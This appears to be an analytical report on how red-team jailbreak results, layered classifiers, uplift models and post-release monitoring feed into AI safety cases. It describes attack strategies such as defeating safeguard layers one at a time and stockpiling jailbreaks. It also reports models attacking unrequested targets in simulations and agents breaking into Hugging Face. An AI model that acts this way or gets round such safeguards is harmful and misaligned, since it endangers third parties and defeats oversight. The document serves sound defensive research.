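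Nobody had jailbroken these models. The UK AI Security Institute explains that it had allowed internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers to measure the models' full ability. In its reply, OpenAI (2026) attributes two of the 19 actions to GPT-5.6 Sol and points out that such test configurations don't show how its models behave in public use.

OpenAI is right that these tests don't measure how well the classifiers resist a hostile user. They do show that a user who gets past the classifiers reaches a model that may attack targets nobody asked it to attack. The same applies to the UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026). With the classifiers off and every action simulated, Astra attempted such attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5. A safety case can use these results to estimate the harm that would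 follow a jailbreak, but not how likely a jailbreak is.

### Biology and cybersecurity

Outside tests suggest that safeguards against biological misuse are stronger than those against cyber misuse. FAR.AI's random search found no universal jailbreak for biology on any of the four models, but it found them for every other domain on Grok and Gemini. Grok's biology safeguards also seem to have improved. Ten of the red-teamer's combinations were universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3, and none were on the later Grok 4.5. Grok's safeguards in the other domains were as weak as before or weaker.

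Part of the gap may come from the grading. FAR.AI compared its automated graders with human judgements of 600 answers. The graders produced few false positives, but they missed 33% of the real jailbreaks in biology, compared with 11% in cybersecurity. If they missed a third of successful answers at random, even a jailbreak that worked on every biology question would score about 67% on average, below the 75% needed. The misses probably aren't random, though. The graders also missed 27% of real jailbreaks for explosives, yet FAR.AI found many universal jailbreaks in that domain.

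OpenAI's figures show a similar pattern. On a set of difficult test cases, its monitoring system for GPT-5.6 caught 94.8% of high-risk biology content and 80.6% of high-risk cyber content. The cyber rate is probably lower largely because defenders and attackers make similar requests. OpenAI's account of the Institute's tests gives results only for cyber misuse, so it is unclear how the biology safeguards would have fared against the same experts.

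FAR.AI's results are a reason not to treat chemical and biological weapons as one category, as developers often do. On Grok 4.5, a universal jailbreak for chemical weapons cost about $102, the least of any domain, while random search found none for biology. A developer who tested such a model only on biology and claimed protection against both would be badly wrong about chemical weapons.

The differences between companies are even larger. techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* notes that the Institute also found substantial variation in protection between developers. FAR.AI attributes the strength of the best safeguards to more than a year of work on several layers of defence. Anthropic deployed its classifiers in May 2025, and OpenAI followed with a layered system that July.

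### Do layers multiply?

Suppose that a developer has three layers of safeguards and each misses 10% of attacks. If they fail independently, the share that gets past all three is

$$0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.001,$$

or 0.1%. But an attack that misleads one layer is often the kind that misleads the others. If an attack that passes the first layer has a 50% chance of passing each later one, the share is

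$$0.1 \times 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.025,$$

or 2.5%, which is 25 times as many. The developer therefore needs to know how often the second layer misses the attacks that got past the first. How often it misses attacks in general can be a very misleading substitute.

OpenAI's figures for GPT-5.6 allow a rough test. The company reports how much high-risk content its monitoring system catches by checking the user's prompt, by checking the model's answer, and overall. The table shows how much the system misses in each case, assuming "overall" means at least one of the two checks caught the content.

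| Domain | Missed in the prompt | Missed in the answer | Missed by both if independent | Missed overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 12.3% | 10.3% | 1.3% | 5.2% |
| Cybersecurity | 25.1% | 20.2% | 5.1% | 19.4% |

In both domains, the system missed about four times as many cases as it would have if the checks were independent. In cybersecurity, checking the prompt as well as the answer reduced the miss rate only from 20.2% to 19.4%. The test cases were deliberately difficult examples, not a sample of jailbreaks. The two checks also belong to the same monitoring system, and layers that work in different ways should do better.

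OpenAI tries to "decorrelate" its safeguards by training the model's refusals separately from its classifiers and offline safeguards. For Sol, it also added classifiers that read the model's internal activity, as Anthropic's probe does. FAR.AI recommends a similar mixture, with separate checks on the request, the model's reasoning, its internal activity and the answer. This variety probably helps, but a developer still has to measure how much. The simplest way is to collect attacks that passed one layer and run them against each of the others.

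McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2026) found that attackers can defeat layered safeguards one stage at a time. This makes it important to hide which layer blocked a request. If each variation of an attack has a 10% chance of getting past each of three independent layers, an attacker needs about 1,000 tries on average to beat all three at once, but only about 30 if they can work on each layer separately and combine the results. The Institute's testers could see how each classifier had labelled their attempts, which may partly explain why they needed only hours.

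### What a safety case can take from an outside test

A safety case should state who chose the scope of any outside test it cites. For GPT-5.5, the Institute used malicious cyber requests that OpenAI had provided, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The source of the requests hardly matters here, because the testers got past the safeguards on every one. If they had failed, a sceptic could reasonably ask whether OpenAI had provided only requests that its safeguards were built to stop. FAR.AI wrote its own requests, but chose ones with as little innocent use as possible. Its good results for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are therefore weaker evidence of how the safeguards handle ambiguous requests, which are common in cybersecurity.

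The developer also has to show that the tested version is the one people use. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI changed its safeguards after the Institute's test, and The Decoder reports that the Institute did not verify the final fix. For GPT-5.6, the Institute attacked versions that OpenAI kept changing. FAR.AI avoided this problem by testing the public API, but its results go out of date too. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), an update from 6 August, introduced a new version of Sol in ChatGPT and kept the July version in Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. OpenAI says the new version has the same set of safeguards. But OpenAI trains and tunes the classifiers that read internal activity separately for each model, so a test of the July version doesn't show how well the classifiers work on the August one.

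Some of the evidence is unpublished, often for good reason, since a full account of a jailbreak would help attackers. FAR.AI removed details from its public paper and offers the complete version to governments, safety institutes, developers and established security researchers. It also showed the companies that version before publication so they could fix weaknesses. Some of the jailbreaks it counted may therefore have stopped working by the time the scores appeared.

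For GPT-5.6 Sol, the public depends largely on OpenAI's summary. As of mid-November 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's blog listed no post about that model's safeguards. The summary doesn't give the number of rounds, the total hours or the number of jailbreaks, so outsiders can't tell whether later rounds took the experts longer than earlier ones. A developer could publish the time spent in each round without helping attackers. It could also let an independent reviewer read the full findings and state publicly which claims in the safety case the findings support.

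## How can red-team results be turned into an estimate of risk?

Red-teaming produces figures such as hours spent, dollars spent and jailbreaks found. To decide whether to release a model, a developer needs to know how much harm it would add once attackers have tried to get past its safeguards. In their 2025 safety case, Clymer and colleagues give a method for estimating this harm from red-team results. The developer first measures how long it takes to evade the safeguards, then estimates how many attackers would still succeed despite the delay.

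### Evasion-cost curves

For each tester, the developer plots the number of harmful requests the model answered against the time the tester spent on evasion. The shape of the curve depends on the kind of jailbreak the tester finds. In the invented figures below, tester A finds a new narrow jailbreak every five hours. Tester B finds nothing for 60 hours, then discovers a universal jailbreak that yields four answers an hour.

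| Hours spent | Requests answered for tester A | Requests answered for tester B |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4 | 0 |
| 40 | 8 | 0 |
| 60 | 12 | 0 |
| 75 | 15 | 60 |

An average of the two would describe neither, so Clymer and colleagues combine all the curves into a distribution, which shows how likely an attacker is to have obtained a given number of answers after a given time.

The developer also has to extrapolate the curves, because an attacker may work for much longer than any tester. If the test had ended after 50 hours, tester B's curve would have shown no sign of the later jump. If red-teaming continues after release, as Clymer and colleagues recommend, the developer has less to extrapolate. A developer who tests only at intervals should extrapolate more cautiously.

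Many testers give up before getting an answer to every request, as most did in Anthropic's public challenge. Dropping them from the data makes evasion look too easy, but assuming they would never have got any further may make it look too hard. Some published results, such as the dollar costs in *AI Security Leaderboard*, need converting before they can be used to estimate risk.

Account bans enter the curves as extra hours. The figure comes from the separate red team that tries to get past the identity checks, and experts adjust it for illegal methods that testers can't use. Suppose a tester spends 20 hours getting ten answers and triggers four bans on the way, and the separate team needs 15 hours to open a new account. The evasion cost is

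$$20 + 4 \times 15 = 80 \text{ hours}.$$

Bans account for three-quarters of that. The estimate would be badly wrong if attackers could buy verified accounts cheaply and within minutes, so the experts' adjustment for illegal methods may matter more than the main test.

The main test includes the retraining that follows a discovered jailbreak. During the test, the developer updates its safeguards daily, as it plans to do after release, and also whenever a tester has got three requests answered, because experts judge that a novice couldn't benefit from more than three answers a day. Without this rule, a tester with a universal jailbreak could get through the whole list of requests before the next daily update. If testers rarely find jailbreaks, the developer can make several variations of each one and give them to different testers to get more evidence of how well the updates work.

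### The uplift model

The curves alone sometimes show that getting an answer out of the model takes more time than the answer saves, in which case attackers gain little from it. For less clear cases, Clymer and colleagues propose an "uplift model", a set of formulas that converts evasion time into expected harm. As in the rest of their safety case, they count only efforts of more than two weeks as attempts.

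| Symbol | Meaning | Where the developer gets it |
|---|---|---|
| $a$ | Expected number of attempts a year | Threat experts |
| $D$ | Expected damage from a successful attempt | Threat experts |
| $f(t)$ | Distribution of how long people keep trying | Threat experts |
| $p_{\text{none}}(t)$ | Chance that an attempt of length $t$ succeeds without the AI model | Threat experts |
| $p_{\text{pre}}(t)$ | The same chance with the unguarded model | Threat experts, using capability tests |
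| $Q$ | Requests an attacker makes per day with the unguarded model | Threat experts, using capability tests |
| $E(r)$ | Total time needed to evade safeguards for $r$ requests | Red-teaming |

Only the last of these comes from red-teaming. The uplift $U$ is the risk with the guarded model minus the risk if the developer had released nothing:

$$U = R_{\text{post}} - R_{\text{none}}.$$

In each situation, the risk is the number of attempts, times the damage per success, times the average chance of success:

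$$R_{\text{none}} = aD\int_0^\infty p_{\text{none}}(t)\,f(t)\,dt, \qquad R_{\text{post}} = aD\int_0^\infty p_{\text{post}}(t)\,f(t)\,dt.$$

In the paper's formula for $R_{\text{none}}$, $p_{\text{pre}}$ is almost certainly a misprint for $p_{\text{none}}$, because Clymer and colleagues define $p_{\text{none}}$ as the chance of success with no AI assistant and describe the baseline the same way. As printed, the formula would compare the guarded model with the unguarded one and give a negative uplift for any safeguards that worked.

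One more formula gives $p_{\text{post}}$, the chance of success with the guarded model:

$$p_{\text{post}}\!\left(\frac{r}{Q} + E(r)\right) = p_{\text{pre}}\!\left(\frac{r}{Q}\right).$$

With the unguarded model, an attacker needs $r/Q$ days to make $r$ requests. Safeguards add $E(r)$ days, but an attacker who persists gets the same answers and therefore has the same chance of success. In this risk model, safeguards reduce risk because some attackers give up before getting those answers.

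### A worked example

Suppose, using invented figures, that there are 100 attempts a year. An attacker makes two requests a day with the unguarded model, and each request takes an extra day of evasion with the guarded one. Thirty days of work with the unguarded model involves 60 requests, so evasion adds 60 days and the same work takes 90 days with the guarded model.

| Length of attempt | Attempts a year | Chance without AI | Chance with unguarded model | Chance with guarded model |
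|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 80 | 0 | 0.5% | 0 |
| 90 days | 15 | 0.1% | 3% | 0.5% |
| 270 days | 5 | 1% | 10% | 3% |
| Expected successes a year | | 0.065 | 1.35 | 0.225 |

For example, the last figure in the bottom row is $15 \times 0.5\% + 5 \times 3\% = 0.225$. Without safeguards, the uplift would be $1.35 - 0.065 = 1.285$ successful attacks a year. With safeguards, it is $0.225 - 0.065 = 0.16$, or about one extra success every six years. Multiplying by $D$ converts this to damage per year.

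The safeguards stop all the 30-day attempts, which account for 30% of the successes with the unguarded model. Two-thirds of the remaining successes come from the five people who keep going for 270 days. The estimate therefore depends heavily on the number of such people, which is hard to know. If there were ten of them and only 75 people who gave up after 30 days, the uplift would rise from 0.16 to 0.26.

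If a universal jailbreak becomes public and takes no effort to use, $E(r)$ falls to zero and the uplift returns to 1.285 a year for as long as the jailbreak works. Clymer and colleagues therefore also simulate a sudden failure after release. The 1.285 figure assumes that a jailbroken model is as useful as an unguarded one, which is no longer an extreme assumption. According to *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026), one technique got at least 92% of queries past Anthropic's biology classifier on three Claude models, while reducing the models' abilities by less than 5%.

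To try other levels of evasion effort, we can assume that the chance of success with the unguarded model rises linearly between the points in the table, starting from zero at two weeks.

| Time needed compared with the unguarded model | Uplift, in successes a year |
|---|---|
| The same | 1.285 |
| 2 times | 0.37 |
| 3 times | 0.16 |
| 5 times | 0.03 |

A developer can also start from a limit on risk and work out how good the safeguards must be. If the limit is 0.2 extra successes a year, evading the safeguards must make the work take about 2.7 times as long. In this example, that means about 0.85 days of evasion per request, which a red team can test. The AI Security Institute, which helped write the safety case, hopes such thresholds will make release decisions more transparent.

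The developer still has to choose the limit. One approach, which Clymer and colleagues suggest, is to require that the guarded model pose no more risk than an unguarded model whose abilities put it in a lower risk category. A company that already considers its older, weaker models safe to release without special safeguards could use those models' estimated risk as the limit.

The formulas have two weaknesses that can make safeguards look better than they are. First, attackers differ in skill and luck. Clymer and colleagues define $E(r)$ as a random quantity but treat it as a single number in their last formula, and a developer who inserts the average can badly underestimate the risk. Suppose half the attackers find a universal jailbreak at once and the other half need five times as long as with the unguarded model. The average time still triples, but the uplift is about 0.66, four times the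 estimate of 0.16. The developer should calculate the risk for each curve and then average the results.

Second, the formulas allow $p_{\text{post}}$ to fall below $p_{\text{none}}$. If evasion made the work take nine times as long, a 270-day attempt would have a 0.5% chance of success with the guarded model, compared with 1% without AI. The calculated uplift would be negative, implying that releasing the model reduces risk. Some attackers might waste months on jailbreaks, but a developer shouldn't count on that, since attackers can stop using the model whenever it isn't helping. A simple correction is to use the higher of the two chances.

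### Testing the six assumptions

Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind the uplift model. They admit that some are false, but say a developer can make all of them conservative, so that any error leads to an overestimate of the risk.

| | Assumption | What would break it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nobody succeeds in less than two weeks | A quick route to harm |
| 2 | The number of attempts a year is fixed, and they are spread evenly | A model or jailbreak that attracts more attackers |
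| 3 | Attempts are independent | Attackers who share jailbreaks or results |
| 4 | AI affects risk only through the time an attempt takes | A model that makes successful attacks more damaging |
| 5 | Attackers make the same requests, in the same order, as they would to the unguarded model | Attackers who avoid well-guarded questions |
| 6 | Attackers want a fixed number of answers a day and gain nothing from more | Attackers who save up questions, or need only a few |

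Assumptions 1 and 6 fail when a few answers are enough. If an attacker needs only five answers in total and getting each one takes a day, evasion adds five days to a project that may last for months. With the other figures from the example unchanged, the uplift is about 1.12, so the safeguards remove only 13% of the added risk. If those answers also let someone succeed in under two weeks, the model will leave out some attacks, because its definition of an attempt excludes anything that short.

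The two-week minimum affects the risk estimate even for projects that last longer than two weeks. In the example, a 30-day attempt with the guarded model makes as much progress as ten days with the unguarded model, so under assumption 1 it has no chance of success. If ten days gave even a 0.1% chance, the 80 short attempts would add 0.08 successes a year and raise the uplift by half, to 0.24.

Assumption 6 causes a further problem. Clymer and colleagues recommend setting the number of requests per day at an upper bound to keep the safety case conservative, but this has the opposite effect in the formula for $p_{\text{post}}$. A higher $Q$ means attackers must get more requests past the safeguards to do the same amount of work, so the safeguards appear to slow them down more. If the developer in the example assumed four requests a day when attackers needed only two, it would estimate an uplift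 of 0.03 instead of 0.16. A developer should therefore use a low value of $Q$ in the formula.

Assuming that an attacker can use many answers a day is conservative when deciding how often to update safeguards during red-teaming. The developer updates them after three answers because it assumes that a novice can't use more in a day. But a real attacker might have 60 questions ready, find a universal jailbreak in the morning and save all the answers before the nightly update. In the red-team test, the same jailbreak would have produced only three answers before the safeguards were updated.

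When attackers change their requests, assumption 5 is the main one that fails. They change them only if they expect it to help, so the risk estimate tends to be too low. Suppose a plan requires 50 answers that take two hours each to get and ten that take 20 hours each, for a total of 300 hours. An attacker who finds the ten difficult answers in a textbook, or gets them from another company's model, needs only 100 hours. Clymer and colleagues partly allow for this by letting testers reword requests and start with the easiest. But testers still work from a fixed list, so the results don't cover an attacker who chooses a different plan. Assumption 4 also fails if the new plan would do more damage.

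Access to the model may also lead more people to try. If twice as many did, there would be 0.45 successes a year with the guarded model, and the uplift would be $0.45 - 0.065 = 0.385$. That is more than twice the original figure, because the extra people would not have tried without the model. The result is the same if the number of attempts stays fixed but each success with the model does twice as much damage. A developer can allow for both by using separate values of $a$ and $D$ for the worlds with and without the model.

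Assumption 3 is less important than it looks. The expected number of successes is a sum, and it comes out the same whether or not attempts are independent, as long as each chance of success is right. But when attackers share a jailbreak, they change one another's chances. If there is a 10% probability that a free universal jailbreak circulates all year, the expected uplift is

$$0.9 \times 0.16 + 0.1 \times 1.285 \approx 0.27.$$

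That small probability adds about 70% to the estimate. A developer who looks only at the average would also miss that several attacks might succeed in the bad year.

### From the estimate to a safety case

Clymer and colleagues arrange their evidence as a tree of claims, each supported by the claims numbered under it. The table follows their numbering, which has no C2.2.1.1. The last column marks the claims they support only with expert judgement.

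| Claim | What the developer claims | Support | Expert judgement alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| C0 | The model doesn't raise risk above the threshold | C1, C2 and C3 | |
| C1 | It could do so only by helping novices along one particular route to harm | Experts' reading of capability tests | Partly |
| C2 | Risk by that route stays below the threshold if the developer keeps its safeguards and follows its policies | C2.1, C2.2 and C2.3 | |
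| C2.1 | The developer corrects a dangerous deployment within a month | Its own policies | No |
| C2.2 | The tests give a cautious upper limit on risk a month ahead | C2.2.1 to C2.2.4 | |
| C2.2.1 | The main red-team test is conservative | The four claims below | |
| C2.2.1.2 | The test requests represent what attackers would ask | Expert assessment | Yes |
| C2.2.1.3 | The tested safeguards are no stronger than the deployed ones | The update rule, and experts' view that three answers a day is the most a novice can use | Partly |
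| C2.2.1.4 | Testers are more capable than novices, with enough resources and good incentives | How the developer hires, pays and equips them | No |
| C2.2.1.5 | The model behaves in tests as it does in use | Arguments that hidden misbehaviour is unlikely | No |
| C2.2.2 | The estimated cost of bans is conservative | A separate red team, with experts' adjustments | Partly |
| C2.2.3 | The uplift model doesn't underestimate current risk | Expert assessment of the assumptions and inputs | Yes |
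| C2.2.4 | It doesn't underestimate the risk over the next month if safeguards suddenly fail | Expert assessment | Yes |
| C2.3 | The resulting estimate is below the threshold | The calculation | No |
| C3 | The safeguards stay in place | The developer's commitments, and the view that no outsider is likely to be able and willing to remove them | No |

The developer needs the three claims marked "Yes" to convert hours of red-teaming into an estimate of harm. Better red-teaming would not make C2.2.3 or C2.2.4 more certain, because those claims concern how attackers behave and how often they succeed.

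C2.2.1.2 is easier to improve. A developer could choose the test requests, as Clymer and colleagues recommend, by recording what novices ask an unguarded model while working on a harmless version of the task. Where there are many routes to harm, they suggest picking tasks that are especially easy to get help with or close to innocent work. If testers can't get help with those, they probably can't get help with the rest. If the real questions are too dangerous to show to testers, a developer can substitute safer ones, but then has to show that the safeguards treat both kinds alike. It can do this by checking that it trained the model to refuse both equally thoroughly.

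The support for C2.2.1.5 is weaker than it was in 2025. Clymer and colleagues dismissed the danger of rare misbehaviour by the model partly because they thought an AI assistant could not cause large-scale harm by itself. That premise is harder to accept for cyberattacks after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. They also thought that models could not yet fake good behaviour reliably enough to pass safety testing. A developer would need to check this again for each new model.

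Anthropic's experience shows how C3 can fail, even though it looks like the easiest claim to defend. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company's blocking classifiers did not run on its human feedback platforms from May 2025, when it first deployed models with these safeguards, until April 2026. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. Anthropic disclosed this in its August 2026 Risk Report.

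The gap arose without an attacker removing anything. In its May 2025 report, Anthropic had planned to keep an inventory of deployed models, check whether it could still apply classifiers to them, and regularly test for consistency across products, but the gap still lasted eleven months. Red-team results for the classifiers don't apply to traffic that never passes through them, so C3 needs evidence from the live system. For example, a developer could regularly send harmless test requests through every channel and check that the classifiers block them as they should.

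### Is an uncertain number better than none?

Anthropic gave no figure in that report because solid real-world statistics are lacking, which also counts against this method. Clymer and colleagues accept that they have "a toy model with highly uncertain parameters", but reply that an uncertain model is generally more helpful than no model. They add that developers should be careful when a safety case is very sensitive to the details. They also warn against making every input cautious, because the resulting false alarms could burden companies unnecessarily.

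Later work supports Anthropic on biological weapons. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) use a similar formula that multiplies the number of attempts by the chance of success and the harm from each success. They found the evidence on biology too thin to produce a defensible limit. Most existing tests measure how well a model provides information for the early stages of an attack. No agreed tests measure how much AI helps with two later stages whose consequences could be the most serious. Experts who estimated $p_{\text{pre}}(t)$ for a biological weapon would therefore be guessing about much of the work involved.

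Anterola and colleagues estimate that public access to a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion a year in harm from cyberattacks. They chose their own illustrative values for the attack rates, success chances and effects of access controls. They also assumed that cybercrime already causes $500 billion of damage a year worldwide, a figure from an estimate with a range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. The added harm scales with this baseline, so that range alone would put it anywhere from about $14 billion to $136 billion. They leave out the benefits of AI to defenders.

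Even so, Anterola and colleagues find that the estimated harm from public access exceeds their reference level of $1 billion, borrowed from a California law, across the whole range. The $68 billion estimate may be far off, but the harm would still exceed that level if the estimate were ten times too high. To bring the harm below $1 billion, a developer would have to reduce attackers' effective access to about 1.5% of what the public would have. Anterola and colleagues don't claim that any existing safeguards achieve this. Auditors would first have to measure how well the safeguards resist jailbreaks, how often impostors pass identity checks and how often misuse escapes monitoring.

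Giving risk estimates as numbers also makes it easier to see where people disagree. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) presents nine models of AI-assisted attacks. Human experts and language models simulating experts estimated how the number of attackers, their chances of success and the resulting harm vary with a model's benchmark scores. The researchers used Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a calculation many times with randomly chosen inputs, to see how uncertainty in the estimates affects the result. They argue that using numbers helps people refine estimates together in a way that verbal ratings alone do not. A companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), divides the process into six steps and suggests that a developer can use the results to direct safeguards at whichever ability opens a route to harm.

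Simulation can't correct a mistake that all the experts share. If they all wrongly believe that novices give up within a month, the calculated range will be narrow and wrong. Simulated experts may make this worse, since language models learn from similar texts and may make the same mistakes.

Anthropic's objection applies most strongly to $a$ and $D$, because attacks of this kind are so rare that there is little to count. But both cancel out when a developer compares the guarded model with the unguarded one. In the example, the safeguards remove about 88% of the uplift whether there are ten attempts a year or 10,000. A developer who rejects any absolute figure could still publish this percentage, along with the assumptions behind it about how long people keep trying and how their chances improve.

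Such a calculation can also include Anthropic's forecast that a public jailbreak will be available on at most one day in every five to ten. Suppose attackers in the example work as fast as they would without safeguards on those days, and a third as fast on all others. The uplift is then about 0.23 if a jailbreak is available one day in ten and about 0.3 if it is available one day in five, compared with 0.16 if none ever is. If attackers can save their questions for days when a jailbreak works, the uplift returns to most of its original 1.285. Anthropic's forecast is therefore much more reassuring if attackers need a steady supply of advice, and a developer could test whether they do.

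In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic still describes the risk from known types of chemical and biological weapons as "very low but not negligible". According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the August report contains a formal model of the risk that AI systems themselves misbehave, but a less formal analysis of chemical and biological weapons.

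A numerical estimate would give reviewers something to challenge. In the example, each attempt adds 0.0016 expected successes. With a limit of 0.1 extra successes a year, the developer's argument holds only if there are no more than about 62 attempts a year. Nobody knows the true number, but a reviewer who thinks it is closer to 500 can ask the developer to defend the lower figure.

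## What can monitoring show after release, and can the response be fast enough?

A developer's estimate of risk goes out of date as attackers learn. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) trained a jailbreak detector on one month of conversations and left it unchanged. Over the following months, the detector missed a growing share of jailbreaks. A developer whose safety case depends on classifiers therefore has to keep checking them for as long as the model is available, learn of new jailbreaks, and repair the safeguards before anyone gets enough help to cause serious harm.

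### Where warnings come from

Anthropic planned in 2025 to learn about jailbreaks from its own monitoring, a bug bounty and hired threat intelligence firms. Developers also hear about jailbreaks from outsiders who aren't involved in any of these.

| Source | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Offline monitoring | Jailbreaks that people use on the developer's own service | Conversations nobody stored, and misuse that looks harmless |
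| Bug bounty | Techniques that skilled people find and choose to report | Techniques that people keep, sell or publish elsewhere |
| Threat intelligence | Jailbreaks on forums and black markets, and leaked API keys | Techniques that pass only between people who trust each other |
| Outside reports | Weaknesses that researchers, customers or governments come across | Anything the finder has no safe way to report |

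Offline monitoring has the widest coverage because it can include every stored conversation. No user is waiting for a response, so the developer can use larger and slower classifiers than it could in real time. Anthropic thinks these slower classifiers can outperform its real-time ones, and hoped to use them to measure how often people discover jailbreaks.

An offline classifier can still overlook a technique that is unlike its training examples. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes one remedy, a safeguard that the vendor Sangfor runs for its customers and that looks for unusual conversations. The system measures how far each conversation lies from the nearest training examples and keeps any conversation beyond a cutoff that only 1% of the training examples would exceed. Staff confirm a failure before the system trains on it. But in practice, Sangfor learns mainly from its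 customers about harmful topics it hadn't covered, such as when a bank notices requests for help with illegal gambling.

*Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (2026) proposes testing whether any known kind of attack explains a run of recent requests, taken together. The detector uses numbers the model computes internally before it answers, so it can raise an alarm without information about whether the attack worked. An alarm does not show that the unusual requests are harmful. People often ask models about new things, so someone has to review the alarms.

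The bounty pays people to look for jailbreaks that monitoring misses. In 2025, Anthropic's paid $1,500 to $26,000, with more for jailbreaks that worked on more questions and produced better answers. The threat intelligence firms watched for jailbreaks aimed at chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and for stolen API keys, especially those of customers exempt from the classifiers.

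Some useful warnings come from people who have no access to a developer's logs. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant*, Cambridge researchers found that the armed group Boko Haram had been using language models to develop and troubleshoot explosives, and that its cells trained each other in jailbreaking. A developer could have seen the requests in its logs but would have struggled to learn about the training.

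Outside reports can also reach the developer late or without enough detail to act on. When the US government ordered the restrictions on Fable 5 on 12 June 2026, its letter did not describe the problem. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* says that the government had given only verbal evidence of a jailbreak, and that the company had reviewed a report it believed to be the source. Amazon researchers wrote the report.

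### The cost of keeping conversations

Offline monitoring requires the developer to store what customers write, which may include medical records, unpublished research or a company's source code. Stored conversations can leak, and a court may order the developer to hand them over. Many businesses therefore negotiate "zero data retention", under which the developer keeps nothing.

Anthropic requires 30-day retention of prompts sent to Fable 5. The Executive Brief's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5, but keeps prompts 30 days* reports that the rule also covers some customers with zero-retention terms, and warns that discovering it too late could derail a company's plans. Anthropic concedes that the change "carries real costs for us with customers", but says it needs the data to research and mitigate jailbreaks.

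A 30-day retention period is short compared with the misuse that worries Anthropic most, which it expects to take weeks or months. If an attacker works on a weapon for 90 days and the developer deletes everything after 30, an analyst never sees more than a third of the project at once. Deletion also limits later investigations. If a bounty hunter reports a jailbreak that others have used for two months, the developer can search only the second month's records for earlier users.

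Longer retention would help with both problems but expose more innocent people's data. A developer could reduce that exposure considerably by keeping suspicious conversations for a year and deleting the rest within days. But it would then lose the conversations its monitoring had missed, which are the ones it would most want to search after learning of a new jailbreak technique.

### When is silence evidence?

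If monitoring finds nothing, there may be no jailbreaks in use, or the monitoring may be poor. To tell these apart, a developer has to know what share of jailbreaks it catches. It can find out by planting some. Suppose, with invented figures, that monitoring catches 80% of the planted jailbreaks and then detects eight real ones. The developer can estimate the total as

$$\frac{8}{0.8} = 10,$$

so about two are probably still in use undetected.

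The same reasoning applies when monitoring detects nothing. If $n$ jailbreaks are in use and monitoring catches each with probability $c$, independently of the others, the chance of missing them all is

$$(1-c)^n.$$

If monitoring catches 80% of jailbreaks, two would both go undetected only 4% of the time, so detecting none is good evidence that there is at most one. If it catches 20%, even ten would all go undetected 11% of the time, so detecting none is weak evidence that there are few.

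A developer can plant only jailbreaks it knows about, so the 80% detection rate may not apply to unfamiliar ones. Suppose there are ten familiar jailbreaks, of which monitoring catches 80%, and ten unfamiliar ones, of which it catches 20%. Monitoring will then detect about ten of the 20. A developer who assumes it catches 80% of both kinds will estimate that there are only 12 or 13 in total. Most of the jailbreaks missed will be unfamiliar ones, which the developer understands least.

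Anthropic planned a better test, in which it would run its monitoring on the traffic of bounty hunters and count how many of the successful ones it identified. Bounty hunters invent new techniques, so the result would be some evidence of how well monitoring catches unfamiliar attacks. But they have permission to attack, so they have less reason than criminals to hide from monitoring, and the catch rate for criminals could be much lower.

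Researchers can also simulate unfamiliar jailbreaks by leaving known types out of a detector's training. *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks* (2025) sorts jailbreaks into types, trains a detector on all types except one, and tests it on the type left out, repeating this for every type. A developer who does the same should pay more attention to the worst result than to the average, since attackers will look for whatever the detector handles worst. Even the worst result may overstate how well the detector would handle new jailbreaks, because every type in the test was already known.

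Attackers may also keep a jailbreak unused, in which case no monitoring of conversations can find it. *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)*, a blog post, gives a simple model of why they might. An unused jailbreak has a half-life of $h$ months, after which there is a 50% chance that it no longer works. Meanwhile models improve, and their abilities double every $\tau$ months. The post assumes that each doubling adds as much value to the jailbreak as it has today. The expected value of waiting $\Delta$ months is then

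$$U(\Delta) = 2^{-\Delta/h}\left(1+\frac{\Delta}{\tau}\right),$$

and the best time to wait is

$$\Delta^* = \max\left(0,\ \frac{h}{\ln 2}-\tau\right).$$

The post sets $\tau$ at 4.3 months, based on METR's measurements of the length of tasks that models can complete. At that value, a jailbreak with a half-life of a year is worth saving for about 13 months. If the half-life is less than about three months, the attacker does best to use the jailbreak immediately, which gives monitoring a chance to detect it. Developers who improve their safeguards quickly may therefore also learn more from monitoring.

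The model fits a government or a well-funded criminal group better than a novice, who is unlikely to maintain a stock of jailbreaks. The post calls it "reasonably likely" that some groups stockpile jailbreaks, but cites no observed case. The comparison is with unpublished software flaws, which attackers do stockpile and which have a median life of about five years by one estimate.

### Can outsiders report what they find?

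A small number of bounty reports is reassuring only if people who find jailbreaks can and will report them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (2026) that this is often not the case. Rich Barton-Cooper has found universal jailbreaks in several companies' models, and Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI.

Only OpenAI and Anthropic are said to offer concrete ways to report jailbreaks. For weapons-related jailbreaks, both require researchers to apply to a bounty programme and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's agreement stops researchers from disclosing even jailbreaks it has already fixed, unless the company consents. It is unclear whether researchers may warn another company whose model has the same weakness. Each company grades the reports itself, using criteria researchers can't see, and has a reason to play down successful attacks on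 its own product.

Google DeepMind, SpaceXAI and Meta either exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes or have no programme. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step instructions for a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. This is one person's experience, but one ignored report of this kind is enough to show that the company's silence about jailbreaks is little evidence that none have been found.

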